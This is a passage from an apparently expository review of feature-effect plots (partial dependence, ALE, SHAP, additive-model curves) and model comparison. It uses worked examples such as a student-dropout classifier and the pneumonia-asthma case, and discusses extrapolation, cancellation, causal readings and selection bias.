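The subtraction in an accumulated local effects (ALE) plot keeps the effects of other features out of the curve. Suppose a model predicts x₁ + x₂². When x₁ moves from the bottom of an interval to the top, x₂² appears in both predictions and cancels, so only the change in x₁ remains. Apley tested this on 200 simulated cases in which the two features were nearly equal. Averaging the predictions near each value gave almost the same curve for both features, each mixing the two effects. The ALE curves were close to the true straight line for x₁ and the true parabola for x₂.

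The height of an ALE curve is relative to the average, so +0.08 at age 50 is a difference from that average, not a score. Each interval uses different students, so the rise of 0.18 between 18 and 50 isn't the change for any one student. ALE also takes less computation than partial dependence. It needs two predictions per case, however many intervals there are, while partial dependence needs one per case for every point on the curve. For 1,000 students and 50 points, ALE needs 2,000 predictions and partial dependence needs 50,000.

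### SHAP dependence plots

A SHAP value is the share of a single prediction that the method credits to one feature. Suppose the classifier uses only age and attendance, its average score is 0.20, and a particular student scores 0.50. If we know only the student's age, the expected score is 0.26, and if we know only the attendance, it is 0.40. Age therefore adds 0.06 if we learn it first and 0.10 if we learn it second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.08. Attendance likewise gets 0.22, and the two values add up to 0.30, the difference between the student's score and the average score. With more features, the calculation averages over every possible order.

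In a SHAP dependence plot, each case is a dot, with its feature value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value for that feature on the vertical axis. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents the plot as a richer alternative to partial dependence because the dots spread vertically when the feature interacts with others. In a mortality model from *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the dots for blood pressure were spread out, and colouring them by age suggested that blood pressure interacted with age. The researchers then calculated this interaction separately and confirmed that it caused most of the spread.

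If a model is additive in a feature, the feature's SHAP dependence plot matches its partial dependence curve, according to *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022). When interactions are complex, the dots in a SHAP plot can be hard to read, as *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) points out. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) compares SHAP plots with individual curves on a function whose true shape is known. Both showed that two of the inputs interact, but the SHAP plots made it harder to see that neither input has much effect when both are small.

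### Curves that are part of the model

All the curves so far summarise a model that works in some other way. In a generalised additive model, the curves are the model. For a classifier, it usually has the form

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ),

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), β₀ is a constant and m is the number of features. The algorithm learns a curve for each feature. To make a prediction, it reads the height of each curve at the case's value, adds the heights to the constant and converts the sum to a probability. A component plot shows one of these curves, and no averaging over cases can hide anything in it.

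In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The constant is about −2.2, a 10% risk. The curve for age adds 0.35 at age 86, so a patient of that age whose other curves are all at zero has a risk of about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more, which raises the risk to at least about 30%.

The model also contains ten pairs of interacting features, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs, and the analyst can view each pair as a heat map. If a feature belongs to a pair, its curve shows only part of its effect. Caruana and colleagues' model was slightly more accurate than a random forest, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846.

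Caruana and colleagues refitted the model on 100 random resamples of the patients and drew error bars to show how much each curve varied. The curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86. The first jump has fairly narrow error bars and might reflect changes in activity or insurance after retirement, while the second has wider ones and might be an artefact. They stress that the curves describe correlations, and that some would change if they added or removed features and refitted the model.

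### Probability or log-odds

The same model can have differently shaped curves in log-odds and in probability. Successive increases of 1 in log-odds raise a probability from 5% to 12%, then to 27%, then to 50%. Above 50%, the steps in probability shrink again. A straight line in log-odds is therefore S-shaped in probability, and if the predictions are all low, an analyst may see only the part that bends upwards.

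The scale also affects whether individual curves look parallel. If a missed assignment adds 1 to every student's log-odds, the curves are parallel on that scale but not in probability, where one student's risk rises by 7 percentage points and another's by 23. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) makes the same point about medicine: a treatment that changes every patient's log-odds by the same amount changes their risks by different amounts.

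The average probability and the average log-odds can even move in opposite directions. Suppose one student's predicted probability of dropping out rises from 0.01 to 0.10 between two ages, while another's falls from 0.60 to 0.50. The average probability falls slightly, from 0.305 to 0.300, but the average log-odds rise from −2.1 to −1.1, because a change in probability near zero is a much larger change in log-odds. A university that wants to know how many dropouts to expect needs the average probability. Log-odds are more useful for checking whether a model is additive.

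### The dip at the average glucose value

A partial dependence plot exposed the fault in the diabetes-risk model described earlier. The curve dipped at the average blood glucose value, which was about 105 according to notes from Virginia Tech's *Reading Group* (2019).

The curve alone couldn't show that the dip was a mistake, because for many measurements, such as body temperature, risk is lowest in the middle of the range. The analyst had to know that diabetes risk should rise with glucose, and that someone had filled in missing readings with the average. The histogram under the curve was a clue, because it showed that most patients had exactly the same value. Krause and colleagues present the case as an example of debugging and don't report a fix.

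*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar fault and explains how to repair it. The paper uses an additive model to predict deaths in intensive care. One feature is the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs get oxygen into the blood. Low values are dangerous, and values around 1,000 are healthy. As expected, the predicted risk fell as the ratio rose, but it also dropped suddenly at about 323. The ratio was missing for 60% of patients, mostly because doctors could see that their oxygen was good and so did not measure it. The data preparation had given all these patients the average, 323.6.

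The drop barely affected accuracy, because the low prediction was right for the untested majority. But a patient with a measured ratio of 323 would also get a low score, despite being at elevated risk. Two groups with different risks share the same value, so redrawing the curve wouldn't help. Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing readings their own code, such as −1, so the model can learn a separate risk for those patients.

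They also tried two more sophisticated ways of filling in the missing ratios, which estimate each one from the patient's other features or from similar patients. Both made the problem harder to see because they spread the untested patients over a wide range of low values. This lowered the predicted risk for many sick patients without leaving a single conspicuous drop.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model predicts a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Researchers had already found this pattern without a plot. In the mid-1990s, a project trained several kinds of model to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital, and one that learns readable rules produced the rule that asthma lowers risk.

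Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Using the model to send them home because of their good survival rate would take away the care that kept them alive. To notice this problem, a reader had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and to explain it, they also had to know how the hospitals treated these patients.

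The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the team decided not to use them on patients. If the rule system had learned the pattern from the data, the networks had surely learned it too, and nobody could tell what else they had learned. The team used logistic regression instead, where the weight for asthma was easy to change. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, describe the case as a demonstration that a black-box model had learned the pattern, but the team only inferred that the networks had learned it.

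Two decades later, the additive model's component plots showed the asthma pattern again, as well as new patterns in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause is again that these patients get earlier or more aggressive care, but they call for further investigation before anyone changes those curves. The rule system had not produced a rule about chest pain, according to AAAS's summary of a talk on this work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

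For asthma, they describe two repairs. An analyst can delete the curve, so that asthma has no effect on the predicted risk, or an expert can redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They don't report using a repaired model on patients. Deleting the curve would still leave the predicted risk too low if asthma is dangerous without intensive care. The expert can't tell from the data how high to redraw it, because so few of the patients with asthma went without that care. Held-out accuracy doesn't help either, because the held-out patients received the same treatment, so a safer model would probably look slightly worse on them.

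Whether the curve is wrong depends on what the model is for. In the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who need to forecast deaths under the care patients usually get.

Chen and colleagues did repair a curve fitted to the same pneumonia data. Heart rate was missing for 91% of the patients, usually because it was normal, and the records had a 0 instead. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125, so the model filled the gap from the dangerous rates on either side. As a result, a normal heart rate added 0.22 to the log-odds of death, while a 0 lowered them by 0.04. This does no harm as long as hospitals keep recording normal rates as 0, but if one began to enter the real number, its healthiest patients would appear to be at higher risk. Chen and colleagues redrew the curve between 38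 and 125 at about the level for 0. The change has no effect on measured accuracy because no patient in the data has a recorded rate in that range.

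## When does a feature-effect curve mislead?

A histogram of heart rates is enough to show the gap between 38 and 125 in the pneumonia data. Gaps in combinations of features are harder to see, because two values can each be common but never occur together.

### Extrapolation

Suppose the dropout records also include years of work experience. To compute the partial dependence at age 18, we set every student's age to 18 and leave their experience unchanged. A 40-year-old with 15 years of experience becomes an 18-year-old with 15 years of experience, which is impossible. The classifier still scores this record, and the score goes into the average. If 300 of the 1,000 students have too much experience for an 18-year-old, and their altered records score 0.60 on average while the other 700 score 0.20, the height of the curve at 18 is 0.32, and more than half of that comes from the impossible records.

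Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, is more concerned about sensible feature combinations that the training data lack than about impossible ones. A flexible model learns from nearby cases, so its predictions far from any case are unreliable. Correlation between features creates these gaps in the data. If experience rises with age, the data contain hardly any young students with long experience or older students with none, but partial dependence uses both combinations. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes highly correlated features as the usual situation in supervised learning.

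Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal how badly a model predicts in regions without data, because the held-out data have the same empty regions. Grömping simulated 2,000 cases with two features that had a correlation of −0.9, then fitted a linear model of the correct form and two random forests. All three explained 95% or 96% of the variance in the training data. On an even grid that included the empty regions, the linear model's mean squared error was 0.04, while the forests' errors were 133 and 336.

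Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of this extrapolation. The method changes a student's age only within a short interval around the real one, so it might score the 40-year-old at 38 and 42, but never at 18. Apley compared ALE with partial dependence on 50 simulated datasets with two nearly equal features, fitting a neural network to each. The networks explained about 97% of the variance, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time.

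ALE avoids implausible inputs only if its intervals are short. With an age interval from 30 to 50, it would still score a 44-year-old with 20 years of experience as if they were 30, which implies that they started work at age ten.

### The case against ALE

Grömping nevertheless calls ALE plots "defective", because they move part of an interaction between correlated features into the curve for a single feature. In the simulations, the true outcome was

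200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂,

where x₁ averages 10. The average slope for x₂ is therefore −0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 0.5. For a model that has learned this formula, partial dependence is a straight line with that slope, however the features are correlated. The ALE curve is straight only if they are uncorrelated. With a correlation of −0.9, its slope falls from 0.86 at x₂ = 40 to 0.14 at x₂ = 60. With a correlation of +0.9, the slope rises from 0.14 to 0.86 instead.

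This happens because ALE averages over the cases in each interval. With a negative correlation, cases with a high x₂ tend to have a low x₁, which makes the slope for x₂ smaller. The model is the same in every version and has no squared term, but a reader who saw only the ALE curve would think the effect of x₂ levels off or accelerates.

Apley had noticed the same behaviour in the model x₁x₂, where both features average zero. Partial dependence on x₁ is flat, but if the features are positively correlated, the ALE curve is a U-shaped parabola. Apley argues that the parabola may be more revealing, because raising x₁ increases the prediction for most cases with a positive x₁, where x₂ is usually positive too, and decreases it for most cases with a negative x₁. Apley also considers the debate to have little practical importance, since nobody should read a single-feature curve alone when there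 are strong interactions.

Grömping's objection is correct, but it favors partial dependence only if the model is accurate everywhere, and few flexible classifiers are. In Grömping's simulation, the worse of the two forests had an almost flat partial dependence curve, while its ALE curve had roughly the right slope in the middle of the range.

As an alternative, Grömping proposes stratified partial dependence. The analyst groups the cases by a feature correlated with the plotted one and draws a separate curve for each group, covering only the values that occur in that group. The curve for students with more than ten years of experience might start at age 28. Grömping tried this on a random forest that predicts the fuel economy of 392 cars, whose engine size and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. As engine size increased, predicted miles per gallon fell steeply among the least powerful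 cars but barely changed among the most powerful.

### Cancellation

A single curve for all the cars would have averaged these differences away. In an extreme case, the average can hide an effect completely. Suppose x₁ runs from −1, for a student with only daytime classes, to +1, for one with only evening classes. Half the students have no daytime job (x₂ = +1) and half have one (x₂ = −1). The classifier's score is

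0.5 + 0.4·x₁·x₂.

| Timetable (x₁) | Score without a daytime job | Score with a daytime job | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (all daytime) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0 (half and half) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 (all evening) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The partial dependence curve is flat because x₂ averages zero. A tutor who saw only this curve would conclude that the timetable is irrelevant, although it can change any student's score by 0.8. If 60% of the students had no daytime job, x₂ would average 0.2, and the curve would rise from 0.42 to 0.58. It would then understate the effect for students without jobs and slope in the wrong direction for students with jobs.

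ALE doesn't solve this problem. If timetable and job are unrelated, each interval contains equal numbers of rising and falling scores, so the ALE curve is also flat.

Individual curves reveal the cancellation because half rise and half fall. Regional curves show it with less clutter by grouping cases with similar effects and plotting one average per group. Here, a single split by job gives two groups, and the effect doesn't vary within either. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) mentions two regional methods, REPID and GADGET.

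Angelini and colleagues group cases by the shape of their individual curves. For a classifier that returns only labels, they use five groups: always negative, always positive, one switch from negative to positive, one switch from positive to negative, and everything else. In a classifier that predicts diabetes, the partial dependence on age was almost flat, but it hid three different trends among 37.2% of the cases. Grouping by shape shows that effects differ, but the analyst still has to work out what the cases in each group have in common.

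Individual curves also extrapolate, since the 40-year-old's curve still starts at age 18. Grömping therefore recommends marking each case's actual value with a dot on its curve. In the worse forest, the curves tended to rise near their dots and fall elsewhere. The partial dependence curve was almost flat because most of the individual curves were far from their dots at any one value.

### Two kinds of uncertainty band

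Even a curve without these faults would look somewhat different with other data. Heiß and colleagues split the expected squared error at each point of a curve into three parts:

squared error = bias² + variance between refitted models + estimation variance.

Estimation variance arises because the analyst averages over a particular set of students. If the university kept the same classifier but averaged over 1,000 other students, the curve would shift slightly. Suppose setting age to 40 instead of 20 raises scores by 0.10 on average, and the standard deviation of this change among students is also 0.10. The standard error is 0.10 / √1,000, or about 0.003, so a 95% band for the rise extends about 0.006 either way. If everyone's score rose by the same amount, the band would have no width. Heiß and colleagues prove that the estimation variance of a centred partial dependence curve comes only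 from interactions.

An ALE curve is less reliable when each interval contains few students. With 1,000 students split evenly into 50 intervals, each average change is based on only 20.

Variance between refitted models arises because different training data would have produced a different classifier. To show this variance as a band, the analyst refits the model on many resamples of the training data, draws a curve for each and shades the range that contains the middle 95% of them. Suppose this range runs from a rise of 0.02 to 0.18. The narrow estimation band from the previous calculation is still correct for the university's current classifier, but it greatly understates the uncertainty about how age is related to dropping out. Using more students to draw the curve would narrow the estimation band, but not the band between refitted models.

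Neither band includes bias. Heiß and colleagues simulated data with two features that had a correlation of 0.9 and fitted a well-tuned XGBoost model to each of 30 samples of 1,250 cases. When they drew partial dependence curves from held-out cases, the squared error for one feature was about 0.30, and variance accounted for only 0.012 of it. The curves agreed closely with one another but were typically off by about half a unit, when raising the feature by one unit should raise the prediction by one. A band from refitted models would therefore have been narrow and in the wrong place. Extrapolation is the likely cause of the error, since the squared error of the corresponding ALE curves was only about 0.05.

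Plots of errors and calibration need held-out data. For feature-effect curves, however, Heiß and colleagues found in the same simulations that using the training data added negligible bias, even when the model overfitted. The number of cases used to draw the curve mattered more, especially for ALE. With an overfitted XGBoost model, the variance of one ALE curve was 0.10 when they drew it from all 1,250 training cases and 0.60 when they drew it from 250 cases they had set aside.

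They also tried cross-validation, which fits five models, each on four-fifths of the data. It draws each model's curve from the remaining fifth, then averages the five curves. For the overfitted model, this reduced the variance of one partial dependence curve from 0.23 to 0.13. But the averaged curve describes five similar models, and the university would use only one. The simulations also covered only two kinds of model and a few features.

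### Causal readings

A feature-effect curve shows how the model's score changes when someone edits a student's record, not what would happen to the student if the university changed their circumstances. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a pneumonia-detection model that relied on hospital-specific features of X-ray images. Editing those features would change the prediction without affecting whether the patient has pneumonia.

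The difference matters most when a feature is something the university could change, such as attendance. Suppose motivated students attend more and drop out less, but attendance itself has no effect on dropout.

| | Regular attenders | Of whom drop out | Irregular attenders | Of whom drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | 400 | 40 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Unmotivated | 100 | 30 (30%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
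| Total | 500 | 70 (14%) | 500 | 130 (26%) |

A classifier that uses only attendance can be perfectly calibrated, with predicted dropout risks of 0.14 for regular attenders and 0.26 for the others. Its curve falls by 0.12 as attendance improves, but if the university made everyone attend regularly, the number of dropouts would stay at 200. If the classifier also used each student's motivation, its partial dependence on attendance would be 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20 at both levels, correctly showing no effect.

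Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, explain when a partial dependence curve can have a causal meaning. The calculation is the same as a formula by the computer scientist Judea Pearl for estimating causal effects without an experiment. Pearl's formula requires the back-door condition, which refers to a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a curve of attendance, the condition has two parts:

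- None of the classifier's other features is an effect of attendance.
- The other features block every back-door path, meaning every route between attendance and dropping out that starts with an arrow into attendance.

In the example, motivation affects both attendance and dropping out, which creates a back-door path. Including motivation in the classifier blocks it. If the condition holds and the scores are the true probabilities for every combination of features that the calculation uses, then

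PD(v) = P(dropout | do(attendance = v)),

where "do" means that someone sets attendance to v, as opposed to merely observing it. The requirement about scores brings back the problem of extrapolation, since a classifier's scores for combinations it has hardly seen are often wrong.

The back-door condition is hard to check because it depends on causes that may not be in the data. The university has no record of motivation, and nothing in the 1,000 records would show that motivation is missing. As with asthma and pneumonia, held-out accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either. Someone who knows the subject has to draw the causal diagram and justify it, and two experts may draw different ones.

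Adding features can violate the condition. The mark on the first assignment probably depends on attendance, so including it breaks the first part of the condition for the attendance curve. If attending classes keeps students enrolled partly by improving their marks, a curve that holds marks fixed leaves out that benefit. For a curve of marks, however, the classifier may need to include attendance to meet the condition. A classifier can therefore satisfy the condition for one feature and violate it for another, so a page of curves for all the features seldom supports a causal reading of each one.

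An experiment avoids the need for the diagram. If the university required attendance from a random half of its students, motivation could not affect who was in that half, so a difference in dropout rates too large to be due to chance would be an effect of the requirement.

### Design remedies

A better plot can make extrapolation and cancellation easier to notice, though it can't settle a causal question. The simplest improvement is to show the distribution of the data under the curve. Angelini and colleagues draw a bar for each value of the feature and replace each very short bar with a half-circle, so that readers can tell a value with a few cases from one with none. They also replace the curve with a strip of coloured cells, because a smooth line doesn't show how few points the analyst calculated.

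However, bars for a single feature can't reveal an impossible combination. The university may have many 18-year-olds and many students with 15 years of experience, so both sets of bars would show plenty of data. The analyst needs a plot of the two features together, or the dots that Grömping recommends, to see that no student is in both groups.

Plotting every pair of features soon becomes impractical, since eight features form 28 pairs and 56 sets of three. Angelini and colleagues propose *steerable* partial dependence, in which the analyst decides as the work proceeds which combinations to calculate. Their prototype, W4SP, first shows the curve for each feature, with the groups of individual curves below it. The analyst then asks for two-feature plots only where a single curve seems inadequate. To guide this choice, the tool measures how far the two-feature results differ from the single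 curve at each value v:

difference(v) = (1/k) Σ |PD(v, uᵢ) − PD(v)|,

where u₁ to uₖ are the values of the second feature. In the timetable example, PD(v) is always 0.5. With only evening classes, the two-feature values are 0.9 and 0.1, so the difference is 0.4. With a half-and-half timetable, it is zero. The flat curve is therefore misleading mainly at its ends, and the tool would colour those cells accordingly. In a demonstration on the diabetes data, the analyst needed 13 of the 28 pairs and two of the 56 sets of three, which took two minutes to calculate instead of 32.

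Angelini and colleagues asked 11 researchers in machine learning and explainable AI for their opinions of ordinary partial dependence plots and a new method. The participants first worked with the ordinary plots. Seven found the task with single-feature curves easy, but only one said the same of the task with two-feature plots, and more than half complained of mental overload. The team then took them through prepared results from the new method. Nine agreed that it supported the analysis better than the ordinary plots, and two partly agreed. They were most convinced by the savings in computation and least convinced that the new plots were easier to interpret. One said limited experience with such plots made it hard to judge.

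Participants gave their lowest usefulness ratings to the step that reveals cancellation by splitting a curve into groups. The team suggests this was because, in their example, splitting mattered most for age, which had little influence on the predictions. Participants already knew the right answers when they saw the new method, so the study could not test whether the method helps people find them.

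## Can plots help choose between models?

The university will probably fit more than one dropout classifier. Software that builds models automatically can produce dozens from the same records and rank them by a metric such as accuracy. The university can accept the top-ranked model, or have someone compare the leading candidates with plots before choosing.

### From a dataset to an exported model

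The workflow by Cashman and colleagues begins before the analyst has decided what to predict. It has seven steps:

1. **Explore the data.** The analyst looks at linked histograms and a searchable table.
2. **Explore possible problems.** The system proposes prediction tasks by taking each variable in turn as the target. From the university's records, it would propose predicting dropout, but also the mark on the first assignment, or even age.
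3. **Specify a problem.** The analyst picks a task or writes a new one, removes unsuitable features and chooses a metric.
4. **Train models.** Automated software tries many algorithms and settings.
5. **Compare the models.** The system displays the top-ranked models' predictions on held-out data, with a confusion matrix for each classifier and a bar chart of errors for each regression model.
6. **Select** one or more models.
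7. **Export** them for use on new data.

The analyst can return to step 3 at any time. In an invented scenario, a school district employee uses 478 questionnaires to predict whether a pupil's main goal is good grades, popularity or sport. The confusion matrices show that the most accurate model does poorly on two of the three goals, so the employee exports one that does fairly well on all three. A metric that weights each class equally might have led to the same choice, but the matrices were useful because they showed that overall accuracy was the wrong metric for this purpose.

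Cashman and colleagues tested the system with nine data modellers recruited by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each worked with data from a field they knew well and had 24 hours for two tasks. In the first, they looked for prediction problems that interested them. In the second, they received a problem, generated models for it and exported one or more, ranked by how well they expected the models to do on test data. Eight participants completed both tasks, and connection trouble stopped the ninth.

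Participants liked having several models to compare and being able to trace predictions back to the data. One felt like a "prisoner to a fixed menu of options" and warned that such a simple process could lead an unwary user to a model that makes no causal sense.

The study had no comparison group that did the same tasks without the plots or simply exported the top-ranked model, so we don't know whether the plots changed or improved anyone's choice. Comparing the participants' rankings with the software's ranking and with the models' results on the test data could have helped to answer this, but the team reports neither comparison.

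### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

*Boxer* (Gleicher, Barve and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for comparing classifiers on chosen subsets of cases. Each bar in a chart and each cell in a confusion matrix represents a set of cases, which the analyst can select by clicking on it. The analyst can have two selections at once, one cyan and one magenta, and coloured marks in all the other bars and cells show how many of their cases belong to each selection. The analyst can also combine selections, for example to keep only the cases in both.

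Suppose the university has a second dropout classifier that also misses 60 dropouts and raises 80 false alarms, so its accuracy (86%) and confusion matrix are the same as the first one's. In Boxer, the analyst could select each classifier's errors, separate the shared errors from those only one classifier makes, and count how many involve part-time students.

| | Part-time students | Other students | All |
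|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 112 | 678 | 790 |
| Only the first wrong | 26 | 44 | 70 |
| Only the second wrong | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The classifiers share only half of their errors. The first mislabels 36 part-time students (24%) and the second 12 (8%), but the second makes more errors among the other students.

We can check whether such a difference is due to chance with McNemar's test, which uses only the students on whom the classifiers disagree. They disagree on 28 part-time students, and the second classifier is right about 26 of them. If the two were equally good for part-time students, a split at least this uneven would happen about three times in a million, the same as the chance of getting at least 26 heads or at least 26 tails in 28 coin tosses. Among the other students, the first classifier is right in 68 of 112 disagreements,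 which is much weaker evidence of a difference (p ≈ 0.03).

The university could use the second classifier for part-time students and the first for everyone else. On these 1,000 students, that would reduce errors from 140 to 116. The gain would probably be smaller next year, because the university would have chosen the combination after seeing where each classifier did well.

Gleicher and colleagues give a more serious example, with three classifiers that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. One had the best score on every overall metric but identified none of the African American women who reoffended (a recall of zero). The other two did better for this group. An analyst who finds such a group by browsing again faces the multiple comparisons problem and needs to check the finding on fresh data. The paper supports Boxer with worked cases like this one and has no user study.

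### Similar errors, different curves

Two models can also make nearly the same errors but respond to the features differently. This happens in the Rashomon quartet, the four regression models described earlier whose partial dependence curves differ although their performance is almost identical. Biecek and colleagues simulated the outcome as

y = sin((3x₁ + x₂) / 5) + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1/3. Even someone who knew this formula would have a typical error of 0.333, and the four models' typical error is 0.354. About 89% of their squared error is therefore noise, which is the same for all four. This explains why the team found that the models' errors were strongly correlated from case to case. Comparing errors would reveal little here, but the curves clearly differ. When the team added 95% bands, the bands hardly overlapped.

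The models can differ this much because the three features carry much of the same information. The tree is limited to three levels of splits and uses them all on x₁. The random forest chooses each split from a random subset of the features, so it often splits on x₃ instead of x₁, although x₃ has no effect of its own.

The curves don't show which model to choose. An analyst who knew from other sources that x₃ has no effect could reject the forest and the neural network. But the tree is wrong too, because it ignores x₂, and the linear model misses the bend in the sine curve.

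Biecek and colleagues needed about a thousand random seeds to match the four models so closely. They also give a simpler example that doesn't depend on luck or correlated features. It has one feature x, spread evenly from −1 to 1, and a noise-free outcome that rises steeply near zero and then levels off. The best straight line predicts 1.27x, and the best single step predicts −0.73 below zero and +0.73 above. Both have exactly the same mean squared error, about 0.04, but at x = 0.1, where the true value is 0.43, the line predicts 0.13 and the step predicts 0.73.

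### Choosing between accuracy and fairness

Sometimes the best model depends on what people value. In *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020) studied how people choose between models that predict reoffending. They generated a family of models in which reducing the total number of errors always increased the disparity between groups. They measured disparity as the larger of two differences between the groups, one in the number of false positives and the other in the number of false negatives. For a dataset with equal numbers of white and African American defendants, moving from one end of the family to the other reduced the disparity from 158 to 21 but raised the errors from 1,253 to 1,651, an average of almost three extra errors for each point of disparity removed.

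The team recruited 301 online workers and analysed the answers of the 286 who passed an attention check. They assigned participants at random to three groups. Two groups could move a slider to change the threshold and pick a model from a curve of errors against disparity. One of these (93 people) saw the results as a confusion matrix filled with dots, and the other (86 people) read the same numbers as text. The third group (107 people) had no interface.

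On two questions about the trade-offs, the group without an interface got 37% right, the matrix group 56% and the text group 66%. Both groups with an interface did significantly better than the group without one, but the difference between those two was not significant. The benefit may therefore have come from trying out different models, whether or not the results were shown as a picture.

Participants chose very different models. When they weighed false positives against false negatives, 29% picked the model with the fewest total errors. When they weighed errors against disparity, 22% picked the model with the least disparity, 17% picked the one with the fewest errors, and the rest chose something in between. Yu and colleagues report that more people leaned towards reducing false negatives than false positives. It is unclear which way people actually leaned, because the paper describes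 this as a preference for releasing defendants but defines a false negative as a defendant who is released and reoffends.

Participants rated the interfaces about 5.6 out of 7 for helping them find a model that represented their values. The study can't show that they chose well, because there was no correct answer and the group without an interface didn't choose a model. But it shows that a university or court that ranks models by one metric has already decided a question on which people disagree. One of the six experts the team interviewed said that the interface could make the trade-off clear but could not help with "the normative questions".

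### Do people choose better than a metric?

To test whether people choose better models than a metric does, a study must compare their choice with the model that scores best on the metric, using the same candidates and new data. Most studies of comparison tools don't do this. In *Model LineUpper*, Narkar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked 14 data scientists to choose among 16 automatically built models of loan applications. The participants reconsidered their choice as imaginary colleagues asked for an interpretable model, then for one that relied on sensible features, then for fewer bad loans. Most used a plot of feature importance to break ties in the second round. The study did not check whether their choices were better than the model that scored best on the metric. Most participants had compared models in their own work and said they often looked only at performance because making the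 plots took too long.

In *VMS* (He, Raj and colleagues, 2024), 16 participants from the medical field used plots of a small dataset to compare four models that predict how long patients stay in intensive care. They tended to choose the models that performed better on larger datasets. But performance on those larger datasets defined the right answer, so participants could at best agree with a metric calculated on that data. He and colleagues also reviewed 16 earlier systems for comparing models and found that only four had been tested in a formal user study.

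Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) directly compared two classifiers in *Why Should I Trust You?*, though they used lists of words instead of the plots discussed here. They trained both classifiers to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One was trained on the original posts, which contained clues, such as authors' names, that don't carry over to other texts. The other was trained on posts with many of these clues removed.

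| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

In one experiment, online workers with no expertise in machine learning compared two classifiers. They saw up to six posts, with up to six words that had influenced each classifier's decision. In all four versions of the experiment, with 100 people each, they were good at picking the cleaned classifier, which was the better one even though the other had higher held-out accuracy.

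People did better than the metric here because the held-out posts contained the same misleading clues as the training posts, and anyone can see that an author's name is a poor sign of a text's subject. The experiment used only one pair of classifiers with a known fault, so it doesn't show that people would do better when the held-out data are sound.

A follow-up suggests people might do worse. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) had 48 online workers choose between models that answer questions about a text, with the most influential words highlighted. When the worse model followed an absurd rule, people picked the better one 89% or 95% of the time, depending on the highlighting method. When the worse model was more plausible, they picked the better one 85% of the time with one method and 52% with the other, where guessing would give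 50%. The better model's F1 score was about 20 points higher, so anyone could have chosen correctly by comparing scores.

People can choose a better model from plots than from a metric when they recognise a fault that the held-out data share with the training data. Otherwise, a plot may lead them to prefer a plausible model to a more accurate one. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that people choose better from plots than from a metric.

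### Repeated looks at held-out data

Both ways of choosing also make the chosen model look better than it is. Suppose the university tests 20 classifiers, each with a long-run accuracy of about 86%. On 1,000 held-out students, each one's accuracy varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Whichever classifier scores best, its expected accuracy next year is still 86%. But its score on the held-out students would average about 88% if the classifiers' errors were independent, and about 87.6% if each pair shared half its errors, like the two classifiers in the earlier table.

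The same thing happens when an analyst repeatedly adjusts one classifier. Suppose each adjustment changes the labels of 20 borderline students, and each new label is as likely to be right as the old one, so the adjustments don't improve accuracy on average. If the analyst keeps only those that improve held-out accuracy, each attempt adds an average of about 1.8 correct labels in the held-out data. After ten attempts, each on different students, held-out accuracy has risen from 86% to almost 88%, but the classifier is no more accurate for future students.

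Plots can make this bias harder to judge because an analyst who browses errors by subgroup may quickly reject dozens of ideas without counting them, whereas software that ranks 20 models has a record of all 20.

The usual remedy is to divide the data into three parts. The university fits its classifiers on the first, compares them on the second as often as it likes, and tests only the final choice on the third. In one of Boxer's examples, Gleicher and colleagues reserved a quarter of 5,044 films for a final test and compared classifiers on 600 others. The plots showed that the films every classifier got wrong were highly rated ones, which were scarce in the training data. A new classifier that allowed for this did better on the same 600 films that had revealed the problem, but the example includes no result for the reserved films.

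Feature-effect curves drawn from the training data don't cause this bias, because they use no held-out outcomes. Suppose the university rejects a classifier because its predicted risk falls as students miss more classes. If it does so before looking at any held-out results, the held-out accuracy of the classifier it keeps is still a fair estimate.

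## Do people read the plots correctly?

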